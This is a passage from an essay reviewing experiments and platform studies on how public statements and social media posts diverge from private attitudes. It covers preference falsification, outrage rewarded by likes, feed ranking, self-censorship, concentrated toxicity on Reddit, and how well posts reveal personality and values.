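Braghieri couldn't observe private attitudes, so he chose traits and acts that should correlate with them. He measured how much students' sensitive answers revealed about their politics. He also measured how much their answers on mandatory sexual harassment training revealed about their earlier donations and whether they signed an anonymous petition for such training about two weeks later. The 2021 version puts the loss of information at 25 to 50 per cent, and Orlando gives 30 to 50 per cent for the published version. Braghieri chose this measure only after registering the first wave, but he registered the third with the earlier paper attached as a guide to the analysis.

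The appendix to the published article contains a measure that is easier to interpret. Given one randomly chosen San Diego student who identifies as a Democrat and one who doesn't, a statistical model using the private answers would rate the first as more likely to be a Democrat 82 per cent of the time. A model using the public answers would do so 75 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Braghieri also used students' answers about transgender women in women's sports to predict who had given money to Athlete Ally, a group that advocates including them. The figures were 83 per cent in private and 73 per cent in public. He fitted separate models to the two conditions, so the public model already allowed for the usual inflation. Placebo answers predicted politics poorly in both conditions, with no significant difference between them.

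In the first wave, most of the loss came from scrambling, so ranking students by their public answers would have put some of them in the wrong order.

Braghieri's students donated before they answered in public. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, studied help given afterwards. They had people give a cause some token of support, either publicly or privately, and later asked them for more substantial help. People whose first gesture was private helped more. Kristofferson and colleagues suggest that a public token already satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one draws attention to the person's own values and makes her want to act consistently with them. If they are right, a supporter who puts a badge on her profile may be sincere and still do less for the cause afterwards than if she had shown her support privately.

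### What other students guessed

The losses described so far apply to a listener who understands exactly how people adjust their public answers. To test actual listeners, Braghieri showed other students the distribution of public answers to each statement and offered them a better chance of a bonus for accurately guessing the private average.

In the first version of this test, at Santa Barbara in 2020, students guessed the average shifts fairly well, but most didn't realize that who shifted depended on political ideology. The most common guess was that white students and men would adjust more than others, which the data didn't support. As a result, students treated public agreement with certain statements as much stronger evidence of a speaker's politics than it was. For example, they could easily mistake a conservative who publicly endorsed trigger warnings for a liberal.

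Braghieri had helped these students estimate the averages by showing them two worked examples of how public answers corresponded to private ones. In a later version, he gave 656 San Diego students no examples, and they systematically overestimated the distortion. Orlando reports that when nobody drew students' attention to social image in the same version, they tended to take their peers' public answers as authentic. Students therefore adjusted too little when they weren't warned that people perform for an audience, and too much when they were warned but had no examples to calibrate against.

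### When people learn that others agree with them

Public statements can also change while private views stay the same. For *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area in 2018. They truthfully told each person either that Hillary Clinton had won the county containing Pittsburgh in the 2016 US presidential election or that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. They then offered everyone an extra dollar to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation, at no cost to the participant. Half were told that a website for other local participants would show only percentages, and half that it would list individual decisions, with a hint that names might appear too.

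| What participants learned | Authorised the donation, private | Authorised the donation, public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The prospect of publicity cut donations by a third among people who had just read that Clinton won, but made no detectable difference among those who had read that Trump won. The news hardly changed private donations, so it probably didn't make anyone more hostile to immigrants. But it did change what people thought their neighbours believed, as their average estimate of how many Pittsburgh voters agreed with two anti-immigrant statements rose from 43 to 50 per cent.

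A researcher who compared posts from before and after an election could see a similar jump in hostility even if people's values had not changed. The Pittsburgh result suggests that people who already held the view may have become less afraid to show it. Bursztyn and colleagues could distinguish this from a change in values because their experiment included a private condition, which a collection of public posts lacks.

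They also studied how observers judge such donations. They gave 1,830 people who had identified as Democrats $2 each to divide with a donor from the first experiment. The Democrats gave an average of 78 to 81 cents to people who had donated privately, or publicly where Clinton had won. They gave 88 cents to people who had donated publicly where Trump had won, and only 8 per cent gave these donors nothing, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for the others. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the Democrats saw public donations where Trump had won as partly a response to local pressure, and so as weaker evidence of xenophobia. These observers had read the wording that told the donor whether the decision would be public, which made the donor's audience hard to overlook, but they did not know about the extra dollar.

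### Putting a name to a post

The experiment in *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) was closer to posting on a social network than moving a slider for 200 fellow students. In 2021 and 2023, Morales and Samahita asked 3,152 people in the United States whether trans women should compete in women's sports and whether people are too sensitive about race. They then asked for permission to publish the answer on a public Twitter page under the participant's name. They never expected to publish any names, because the recruitment company had refused similar requests before, but participants learned this only at the end. Only 13 per cent said they had thought publication extremely unlikely.

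Only 24 per cent agreed to publish their answers under their names, compared with about 40 per cent of people with strongly liberal views. Conservative answers were more common in the sample, but the people who gave them were less willing to publish them. Readers of the resulting page would have seen a more liberal group than the full sample, even if nobody had changed an answer.

Some people probably did change their answers. In one part of the experiment, Morales and Samahita told some participants about possible publication before they had finished giving their views. This moved the stated views of their adult sample to the left by 0.145 standard deviations, close to the figure Braghieri published for students. The evidence is weaker than that agreement suggests, because it comes from 497 people and the shift is statistically significant only after adjustment for characteristics like age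 and politics. The shift also disappeared among participants who had first read a warning about losing one's job over a social media post. Morales and Samahita suggest the warning may have made people think about free speech and resist the pressure.

People were reluctant to publish for different reasons. Among participants who explained their decision, those with moderate views often said they didn't care much about the issue. Fear of a backlash was more common on the right. Telling people that most earlier participants had agreed to publish, without saying what their views were, raised willingness to publish by about 5 percentage points compared with telling them that few had.

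Even here, participants chose a point on a seven-point scale, which the researchers would have turned into a post. None of them wrote in their own words for friends who might reply. The Twitter page was new and had no established readership, so Morales and Samahita think the pressure would be greater on a real account. However, they and Braghieri chose topics on which one side was clearly riskier to express, and Braghieri's placebo statements suggest that an audience has little effect on much of what people discuss. The experiments also measured attitudes to particular policies, and a student who moves from 6 to 7 on reparations may not have changed how they rank equality and tradition.

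Some researchers have found no effect from being observed. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys* describes large experiments in the United States and Denmark that tried to make people feel observed from the start of a survey. Some of the methods failed to create that feeling. Others did, but they didn't change the answers that seemed most likely to shift. The researchers conclude that social scientists should worry less about this bias in online surveys. A general sense of being observed may matter less than the prospect of particular people reading one's views on a topic they care about. But the result would be the same if people performed just as much when they thought nobody was looking.

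### Anonymous answers can be performances too

All these experiments treat the private condition as the baseline, but *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that people stop managing impressions in private. Condemning selfishness can make a person look trustworthy, and this is most useful when she has no better way to show that she is. In anonymous experiments with 8,440 people, participants reported more outrage at someone else's selfishness when they had no chance to show their trustworthiness by sharing money themselves. If outrage were only a reaction to the selfishness, that chance shouldn't matter. Jordan and Rand argue that people rely on a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake, and keep applying it when it isn't.

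People may also want to think well of themselves. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this concern for self-image from concern for what others think and from fear of material consequences such as a fine. It collects studies that compare people's answers with records of what they did, and most errors made the respondents look better. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85 per cent of tax evaders denied evading tax. Fear of the authorities could explain that denial, but it is less likely to explain why people who cheated in online games denied it to researchers. If private answers are already flattering, the gap between public and private answers understates how much public statements differ from candid ones.

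This objection applies less to Braghieri's estimate of information loss than to his estimate of the shift, because the estimate of information loss doesn't require the private answers to be true. He compared both sets of answers with the same outside evidence, and the private ones predicted it better. But that evidence includes anonymous donations, and Jordan and Rand's argument applies to those too. A student who gives money partly to think well of herself may move her slider towards the generous answer for the same reason. Her anonymous answer would then match her anonymous gift, even though both were partly for show.

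## What platform records show about rewards and silence

Experiments like Braghieri's change the audience for a single answer, but public text builds up over years on sites where readers reward some posts and ignore others. Records from those sites cover far more people than an experiment can but are harder to interpret because the same change in what people read can have several causes.

Suppose 100 residents of Ruth's town each write one post a month about the shelter, and ten of the posts are angry. By summer, a fifth of the posts a visitor reads on the town's page are angry. Any of the three changes in the table would produce this result.

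| What changed | Angry posts written | Calm posts written | Showings of an angry post per showing of a calm one | Angry share of what a visitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| Ten calm residents start writing angrily | 20 | 80 | 1 | 20% |
| Fifty calm residents stop posting | 10 | 40 | 1 | 20% |
| The site makes angry posts more prominent | 10 | 90 | 2.25 | 20% |

If calm residents start writing angrily, either their feelings or their ideas about their readers have changed. If they stop posting, the people who still post may be unchanged. If the site only makes angry posts more prominent, the posts are the same, and software that copied the whole page would still find one angry post in ten. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to follow the same accounts over time, record who is posting, and compare what the site displays with what people wrote.

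### Likes and the next day's outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed the same Twitter accounts over time. To find outrage in millions of tweets, they trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets that people had labelled. A tweet counted as moral outrage if its author seemed to feel an emotion such as anger or disgust over a breach of their own morals, and to blame someone or want them punished.

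Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The researchers tested whether the likes and shares a user received for outrage on one day predicted how much outrage the user expressed on the next day they tweeted. They adjusted for the user's followers, rate of tweeting and outrage over the past week. They also adjusted for feedback on other tweets, because people tend to tweet more of everything when they get more feedback.

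When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. Someone who would otherwise have written 40 outraged tweets would write about one more. The response was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users may have made larger adjustments earlier, in which case the daily figure understates how much feedback changed their tweets over the years.

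The news could produce a similar pattern. After a day of shocking testimony, outraged posts would earn likes, and people would also have something to be outraged about the next day. Brady and colleagues found much the same result when they controlled for events on particular days. They had more trouble explaining why users with ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict. Those users may have picked up the habits of the people around them, or outraged people may seek out extreme networks.

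Two experiments with 120 people each avoided this problem by assigning participants to networks at random. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their new network, either mostly outraged or all neutral, and then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often as they went on. In the second, the group that had seen neutral tweets earned more likes for neutral ones and learned to choose those. Likes can therefore lead people to post less outrage as well as more. But the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes and had them choose between tweets that other people had written. The experiments show that people can quickly learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about such rewards when they are writing about their own convictions.

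Brady and colleagues measured outrage in the text, and caution that platforms may separate expressing outrage from feeling it. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were at around the time they tweeted. Observers inferred more outrage from the tweets than the users had reported. A classifier trained on readers' labels may also overestimate how outraged users feel.

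### Likes and how often people post

Rewards can also change how much a person writes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They adapted a model of how animals behave when they can press a lever for food whenever they like. Posting again soon takes effort, such as finding and uploading another picture. Waiting is costly too, because a person who isn't posting isn't earning likes, and the cost is greater when likes have been plentiful. A simple formula with this shape, for a gap of length τ between posts, is

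total cost = C/τ + R · τ,

where C measures the effort of posting and R is the average rate of reward. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so someone whose rate of reward quadrupled would do best to halve the gap. People in the full model don't know R in advance. After each post they revise their estimate of it, and their posting habits, according to whether the reward was better or worse than they expected.

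For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, this model described the timing of posts better than one in which each person has a fixed average gap between posts. Gaps were about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums they were 8 to 18 per cent shorter. Lindström and colleagues then tested whether likes affect posting by having 176 people post memes for 25 minutes while the number of likes per post switched between 0 to 9 and 10 to 19. Participants waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when they received fewer likes.

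These results concern when people post rather than what they say, but timing affects whose words make up the text. A gap that is 18 per cent shorter means 22 per cent more posts over the same period. If two residents started out posting equally often and only one found an appreciative audience, that resident would go on to write 55 per cent of their combined posts, even though neither had changed her views or tone. This example goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Lindström and colleagues compared the same person at different times. They also found a group of users who barely responded to likes.

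### What a feed selects

The number of likes a post gets depends partly on how many people see it, which a ranking algorithm may determine. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet in any of ten ways, such as by replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested which tweets this algorithm selected in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed without showing them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

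The tweets in the personalised feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. All of these tweets already existed when the study collected them, so the difference can't be due to people changing their tone or stopping posting during the study. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how the platform selects tweets.

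Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm. Engagement and stated wishes therefore conflicted mainly over political tweets.

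The tweets people said they wanted did not show them to be tolerant either. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the personalised feed, but the fall in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the personalised feed. Participants may also have been reluctant to tell researchers that they enjoyed an angry tweet.

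The algorithm's selection matters less to researchers who collect every public tweet than to those who sample from feeds or, like Borenstein and colleagues, keep only posts that many readers approved of. Over time, it could affect everyone's data. If users learn to write what the algorithm promotes, the chronological feed will become angrier too, and comparing it with the algorithmic feed will understate the algorithm's influence. It is less clear that feeds change what readers feel. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and, up to three months later, found no significant effect on their hostility towards the other party.

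### Sharing a petition and signing it

If public approval were a good guide to what people care about, the posts that spread furthest should also move readers to act. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) compared spread with action in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, using 1,286,442 posts that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. They measured outrage in the posts with Brady and colleagues' classifier. Their results are multipliers, where 1 means no association and a number above 1 means that petitions shared with more outrage received more likes, reposts or signatures.

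| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Action and goals | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Group identity ("we", "us") | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Kindness and generosity | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Petitions that expressed more outrage were shared more but did not collect more signatures, and roughly the reverse was true of the other kinds of language. Petitions that spread further did collect more signatures. Leach and colleagues estimate that outrage was linked to slightly more signatures through reposts, but to slightly fewer once they held reposts constant, and that these two associations nearly cancelled out.

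An earlier study had a similar result, though it examined petitions rather than the posts advertising them. Florida International University reports that the least-signed quarter of 45,377 Change.org petitions contained many more moral words.

The data can't show whether outraged people mean what they say, because Leach and colleagues counted signatures for each petition and didn't know who had signed. Someone who wrote a furious post may have signed first and posted afterwards. The totals for a petition also can't distinguish between people adopting an angry tone, angrier people posting, and an algorithm promoting anger. Outrage ranks first among moral appeals by likes and reposts, but kindness ranks first by signatures. Signing takes little effort, but it does require leaving the site and adding one's name, so it is probably somewhat better evidence than a like or repost that a reader cares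 about the cause.

### Posts that people abandon

Records of likes cover only what people published. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) could see when a user had started to write and then given up, which outsiders can't. They studied 3.9 million users for 17 days. According to The Independent, they counted an act of self-censorship whenever someone typed more than five characters and did not share them within ten minutes. They recorded that this had happened, but not what the person typed.

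In those 17 days, 71 per cent of the users abandoned at least one post or comment. HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds* also quotes a figure of 33 per cent for the share of all potential posts that users held back. Users abandoned status updates and posts to groups more often than comments. Das and Kramer connect this to the audience people have in mind, since the readers of a status update are harder to picture than those of a comment, which joins a conversation that has already started.

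They also found that users whose friends were more varied in age and politics censored themselves less, which fits less well with the idea that mixed audiences make people cautious. Perhaps outspoken people make more varied friends, or perhaps people whose friends are alike know exactly whom they would offend.

Some drafts must have been abandoned because the writer was interrupted or a joke stopped seeming funny. On the other hand, the count leaves out everything people decided not to say before they started typing. What the count implies about people's values depends on what the missing posts said, which nobody recorded. Suppose residents start 100 posts about the shelter, half of them in favour, and abandon a third. If they abandon favourable and unfavourable posts equally often, the remaining posts still split evenly. If supporters abandon one post in six and opponents abandon half, the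 total is the same, but 62.5 per cent of the surviving posts are favourable. The Facebook figures fit both cases, so they show that people discard a great deal of text at the last moment, but not whether this skews what remains.

### How many people write the hostile comments

Other people post constantly. *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2023) examined comments from January 2020 to June 2021, using software that scores how hostile a comment is likely to seem. Only 3.1 per cent of accounts had posted at least one comment that scored above 0.9 out of 1 for severe toxicity, but those accounts wrote 33.3 per cent of all comments on the site. Their share of a random sample of comments would therefore be about eleven times their share of a random sample of accounts.

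Most of what these accounts posted was civil. Toxic comments made up only 0.8 per cent of all comments in the study. These accounts also posted about 16 times as many comments each as other accounts, which alone gave their owners more chances to lose their temper. If every comment had a one in a thousand chance of being toxic, someone with 40 comments would have a 4 per cent chance of being on the list, and someone with 600 would have a 45 per cent chance.

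Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the accounts into types and found that occasional offenders wrote about 70 per cent of the toxic comments. These were regular members of their communities, and toxic comments typically made up 2.4 per cent of what they posted. The most persistently abusive type made up 4.3 per cent of the sorted accounts and wrote 3.1 per cent of the toxic comments. Treating a hostile comment as a sign of a hostile person would therefore misjudge many of these people, at least as far as their other comments show.

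Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, used these figures to test public perceptions. Across three surveys with 1,090 people in total, Americans guessed on average that 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. They also overestimated how many Facebook users had shared false news, guessing 47 per cent when the study in question had found 8.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest several reasons, including one from a 2024 review by Robertson, Del Rosario and Van Bavel, *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*. People may notice how much harmful content they see without keeping track of who wrote it, and so assume that many people did.

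How much people overestimate the share of Reddit accounts that post toxic comments depends heavily on the cut-off for toxicity. When Lee and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8, the share of accounts with a toxic comment rose from 3.1 to 13.9 per cent, and at 0.5 it reached 33.1 per cent. Their pooled estimate of people's guesses was 41 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 38 points at the 0.9 cut-off to 8 points at 0.5.

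The accuracy score that Kumar and colleagues report for the strict cut-off, from a test on comments people had rated by hand, implies that it caught only about one in a hundred of the comments raters found toxic. The loose cut-offs produce false alarms. Among comments scoring above 0.8 from accounts that never passed 0.9, fewer than a third were toxic. People still seem to guess too high, but the "3 per cent" figure counts only accounts caught at the extreme end.

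Lee and colleagues checked whether people had misunderstood the definition. They showed 185 participants 20 comments, half of which the software had flagged, and most participants sorted them well. But people can sort a balanced set without knowing how many unpleasant comments the software fails to flag.

Participants were much more accurate about the volume of text. In the first survey, they guessed that accounts that had posted a toxic comment wrote 38 per cent of everything on Reddit; the true figure was 33 per cent. That figure includes all the civil comments those accounts wrote, so it doesn't support Lee and colleagues' inference that people may see about as much toxic content as they expect but attribute it to too many accounts.

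### Misjudging what most people think

Readers who mistake a busy minority for the majority may change what they are willing to say. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when people misjudge what most others privately think, and so go along with a norm that many of them dislike. Suppose most of Ruth's neighbours share her worry about the street. Each of them reads a page of cheerful posts, concludes that nobody else has doubts, and leaves the worry out of their own posts, which makes the page a little more misleading for the next reader.

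Lee and colleagues found a version of this in their third survey, where the 611 participants underestimated how much their fellow citizens shared their wish for less harmful content online. Those who had just read how few accounts post such content made this mistake less. They also felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country, but their general cynicism and their trust in other people did not change.

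People make the same mistake offline. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that people underestimated the popularity of major climate policies by nearly half. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* compared people in the UK and the Arab Gulf, and found that in both places they misjudged social norms about challenging sexist or exclusionary posts. The misperceptions concerned whether speaking up would damage a relationship, hurt others or achieve nothing. Someone who wrongly believes that others disapprove of such challenges has a reason to leave the post unanswered.

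Collecting more text doesn't correct for pluralistic ignorance, just as it doesn't correct for the shared shifts in Ali and Bénabou's model. A thousand posts that endorse a norm are weaker evidence of support than they seem if each author was partly deferring to the others. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* applies the point to machines that learn norms from what people say or do. A robot that took expressed preferences at face value could enforce rules that many members of a community want dropped.

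This kind of evidence is easier to find in surveys than in platform records, because a researcher needs people's private views as well as their public ones. The Pittsburgh experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues included data on both, and it suggests that pluralistic ignorance can end quickly once people learn that others agree with them.

### The same people or different people

Two findings about Reddit seem to conflict on whether hostility depends on the person or the community. PsyPost's *Politically engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic* describes a study of more than 6.3 million users in which people who commented in partisan communities were also more toxic elsewhere, including in non-political discussions. That suggests partisan communities attract different people. But in *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors*, 82 per cent of users who published comments changed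 in toxicity from one community to another, which suggests that people adjust how they write to the community they are in.

Someone can be ruder than average wherever she goes and still be ruder in some places than in others. The accounts that Kumar and colleagues studied fit this pattern. They commented in a median of 27 communities and posted toxic comments in a median of 13 per cent of them. The 82 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because it counts the people who change and gives little indication of how much they change. These comments can't show whether the ruder users are also ruder offline.

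Kumar and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects over time. During the 18 months they studied, toxic comments grew as a share of all Reddit comments, and the accounts that wrote them grew as a share of all accounts. Yet among the toxic accounts that posted every week, 88 per cent showed no trend in how toxic they were. Reddit therefore appears to have become more hostile mainly because more hostile accounts were active, rather than because existing ones grew worse. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the median account on the list had posted only six toxic comments in the whole period, so a change in its behaviour would be hard to detect.

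## How well posts match questionnaires, acquaintances and behaviour

Someone's comments can show that she is ruder than other users, but not whether she is also rude at home. To find that out, researchers need a second source about her, such as a questionnaire, a friend's opinion or a record of something she did. Studies that compare posts with these sources provide the best case for trusting posts, but also some good reasons to doubt them.

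### Personality in a Facebook profile

The most encouraging results concern personality traits, which describe how a person usually behaves and feels rather than what she thinks is important. Psychologists commonly measure five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to experience. In *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization*, Back and colleagues (2010) tested two accounts of profiles. One is that people display the person they would like to be. The other is that a profile is an extension of ordinary social life, since friends can see it, would notice a false claim, and write some of it themselves when they post on its wall.

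The 236 participants, aged 17 to 22, used Facebook in the United States or similar sites in Germany. The researchers saved each profile before mentioning social networks, so that participants could not edit their profiles first. Participants described both their actual personalities and the ones they would ideally have, and in the American sample four close friends also described each participant. Nine or ten strangers then looked at each profile and rated its owner.

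| Trait | Correlation of strangers' ratings with actual personality | Correlation with ideal self, after allowing for actual personality |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Strangers judged every trait with some accuracy, except perhaps neuroticism, and Back and colleagues found no clear sign that people's ideals had misled the strangers. But the accuracy was modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means that the strangers' average rating would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 63 per cent of the time. For a single stranger the correlation was 0.24, which implies 58 per cent.

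The result is also compatible with people flattering themselves a good deal. A correlation depends on how people score relative to each other, so it would not change if every profile flattered its owner by the same amount. Detecting such a shift requires comparing averages, as Braghieri did with public and private answers. People's ideals may also be too similar to be very useful in this test, since most people would like to be kind and calm. With 236 participants, the two figures of 0.11 in the last column are compatible with true correlations slightly above 0.2. The study is good evidence that profiles preserve some differences between people, but weaker evidence that people don't idealise themselves.

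It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond Facebook. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* points out that most people's Facebook friends also know them offline, which makes misrepresentation harder. On pseudonymous forums, readers generally don't know the poster offline, so misrepresentation is easier.

### Hostility on and off the internet

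Bor and Petersen (2022) make a stronger claim of consistency in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*. They found that the people responsible for hostile political discussions were as hostile offline as online, and that these people were driven by a desire for status and drawn to politics. Their eight studies, with 8,434 people in total, included surveys in more than one country and behavioural experiments. They found little support for the popular explanation that political arguments seem nastier online because people evolved to deal with one another face to face and so behave worse when they can't see whom they are talking to. They also offer initial evidence that online discussions feel worse partly because more people can see what these hostile individuals do.

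The rude Reddit users are therefore probably often rude elsewhere too. But in surveys, people describe their own conduct in both settings, and they may make it sound more consistent than it is. The finding also doesn't rule out the effect of likes that Brady and colleagues measured.

A hostile comment driven by a desire for status may reveal something about its author's values, even when it says little about the subject under discussion, because that desire is close to what Schwartz calls power. However, when Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility*, they found that those in less equal and less democratic societies encountered more political hostility on social media. Differences between hostile posts from two countries could therefore reflect the countries' politics as much as the characters of the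 people who wrote them.

### What readers learn from status updates

Profiles are summaries that people write about themselves, but most public text consists of separate remarks about other things, from which readers have to infer what the author is like. Wang, Khuu and Jivotovski (2023), in *The self online*, studied this harder task. They collected the 20 most recent Facebook status updates from each of 158 Cornell University students and removed the names. Six readers saw only the text, and six others also saw the pictures and links. The readers rated each student on six characteristics, and the researchers compared these ratings with the student's own questionnaire answers.

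The readers' ratings barely matched the students' own reports. For readers who saw only the text, the correlations ranged from −0.04 for independence to 0.23 for extraversion, and for the other group from −0.03 to 0.28. Yet the readers tended to agree with one another. Those who saw only text agreed most about how connected the students were to other people, but their ratings of this had almost no relation to what the students reported (0.04). Agreement among readers therefore doesn't show that they have understood the author.

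Some of the mismatch comes from the measures. The questionnaire on connectedness asked about the past week, while readers judged the person in general from updates that might be much older. Wang and colleagues also report that readers underestimated the students' self-esteem, but part of that gap comes from how they converted the scores. They multiplied scores on a scale of 1 to 4 by 7/4 to put them on a scale of 1 to 7, which turns the lowest possible score into 1.75 instead of 1. A conversion that matches both ends of the scales lowers the students' average from 5.48 to 5.26, close to the 5.27 given by readers who saw pictures. Readers who saw only the text still rated the students lower, at 4.91.

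Wang and colleagues also asked the students for ten answers to the question "Who am I?" and asked the readers for ten descriptions of each student. On average, fewer than two of the ten descriptions matched the student's answers, but only 0.1 to 0.2 contradicted them. The rest were about different things. At least in this exercise, the updates left out most of how the students saw themselves but rarely misled readers about it.

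Wu and Zheng (2019), in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, used a similar design with 123 students in China and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Each student supplied 20 updates from the social networks WeChat and QQ, and 14 to 16 strangers rated the student on the five traits from these. The strangers' average ratings correlated with the students' self-ratings at 0.17 to 0.27, even though the students wanted to come across differently from how they saw themselves on four of the five traits, for example as more conscientious and more open.

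The students also guessed how readers would see them. For openness, these guesses correlated at 0.74 with how the students wanted to look but at only 0.10 with how readers rated them. People who try to look open-minded in their posts may therefore believe they have succeeded when readers haven't noticed. This is some evidence that authors can't fully control what their posts reveal.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All three measured extraversion, and the correlations with readers' average ratings were 0.39 for profiles, 0.27 for the Chinese updates and 0.23 to 0.28 for the Cornell ones. Wang and colleagues' results look worse mainly because the other five characteristics they measured, such as independence, were harder to see in the posts. Pictures don't guarantee accuracy either. *Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?* (Harris and Bardey, 2019)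 found that observers' impressions of Instagram users differed from the users' descriptions of themselves, and suggests that an attractive account creates a halo effect.

### Which values a post expresses

Before a post can be compared with its author's values, someone has to decide which values it expresses, and people often disagree about this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans annotate 5,211 posts from Twitter feeds. After completing a short training course and passing a test, each annotator rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values in a more detailed version of Schwartz's list.

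The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. One post was a reminder that some disabilities are invisible. Every annotator saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across all the posts, annotators disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, which is a problem for measuring kindness from text.

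Epstein and colleagues warn that their measure understates agreement. If two annotators each see a trace of a single value, but not the same one, they score about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both see no values, the calculation excludes the case, although they agree perfectly. On the rating scale, an average annotator differed from the others' consensus by about 1.1 points. Agreement also depends on the task. When Borenstein and colleagues asked three annotators to rank posts that the researchers' software had picked as clear, doubtful and unlikely examples of a value, the rankings correlated at 0.63.

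Some of the disagreement among annotators reflects their own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly annotators held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A researcher who treats the majority label as the truth is therefore partly measuring the annotators' values.

After further training on the posts that people agreed about most, GPT-4o predicted an individual reader's ratings better than another person's ratings did, with a correlation of 0.29. Adding each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions raised the correlation to 0.33. The study didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so it can't show whether the readers or the model were right about them.

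### Predicting an author's values

In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd and colleagues inferred people's values from free written answers and compared the results with conventional questionnaires. Epstein and colleagues say this work improved understanding of what people value and how their values fit together, and Borenstein and colleagues cite it as a sign that Facebook data is promising too. However, values are easier to infer from these answers than from social media posts, because a researcher has asked the writers to discuss their values and their friends aren't reading.

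Ponizovskiy and colleagues (2020) built a dictionary of words associated with each Schwartz value, drawing on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Software can use it to score an author by counting words. This is quick and easy to check, but a simple count doesn't distinguish someone who honours tradition from someone who complains about it. Borenstein and colleagues report that when Havaldar and colleagues (2024) applied word lists to tweets from known locations, the results did not correlate with surveys.

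The clearest figures on individuals come from attempts to predict who scores above the median on a questionnaire. As with Braghieri's students, the measure is how often a program would put two people, one from each group, in the right order, so guessing would get 50 per cent. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) got about 60 per cent for Schwartz values. They used a month of records showing which websites 7,633 Americans visited or, for some, which phone apps they used. With the same data, the researchers got 90 per cent for gender and 70 per cent for telling Democrats from Republicans.

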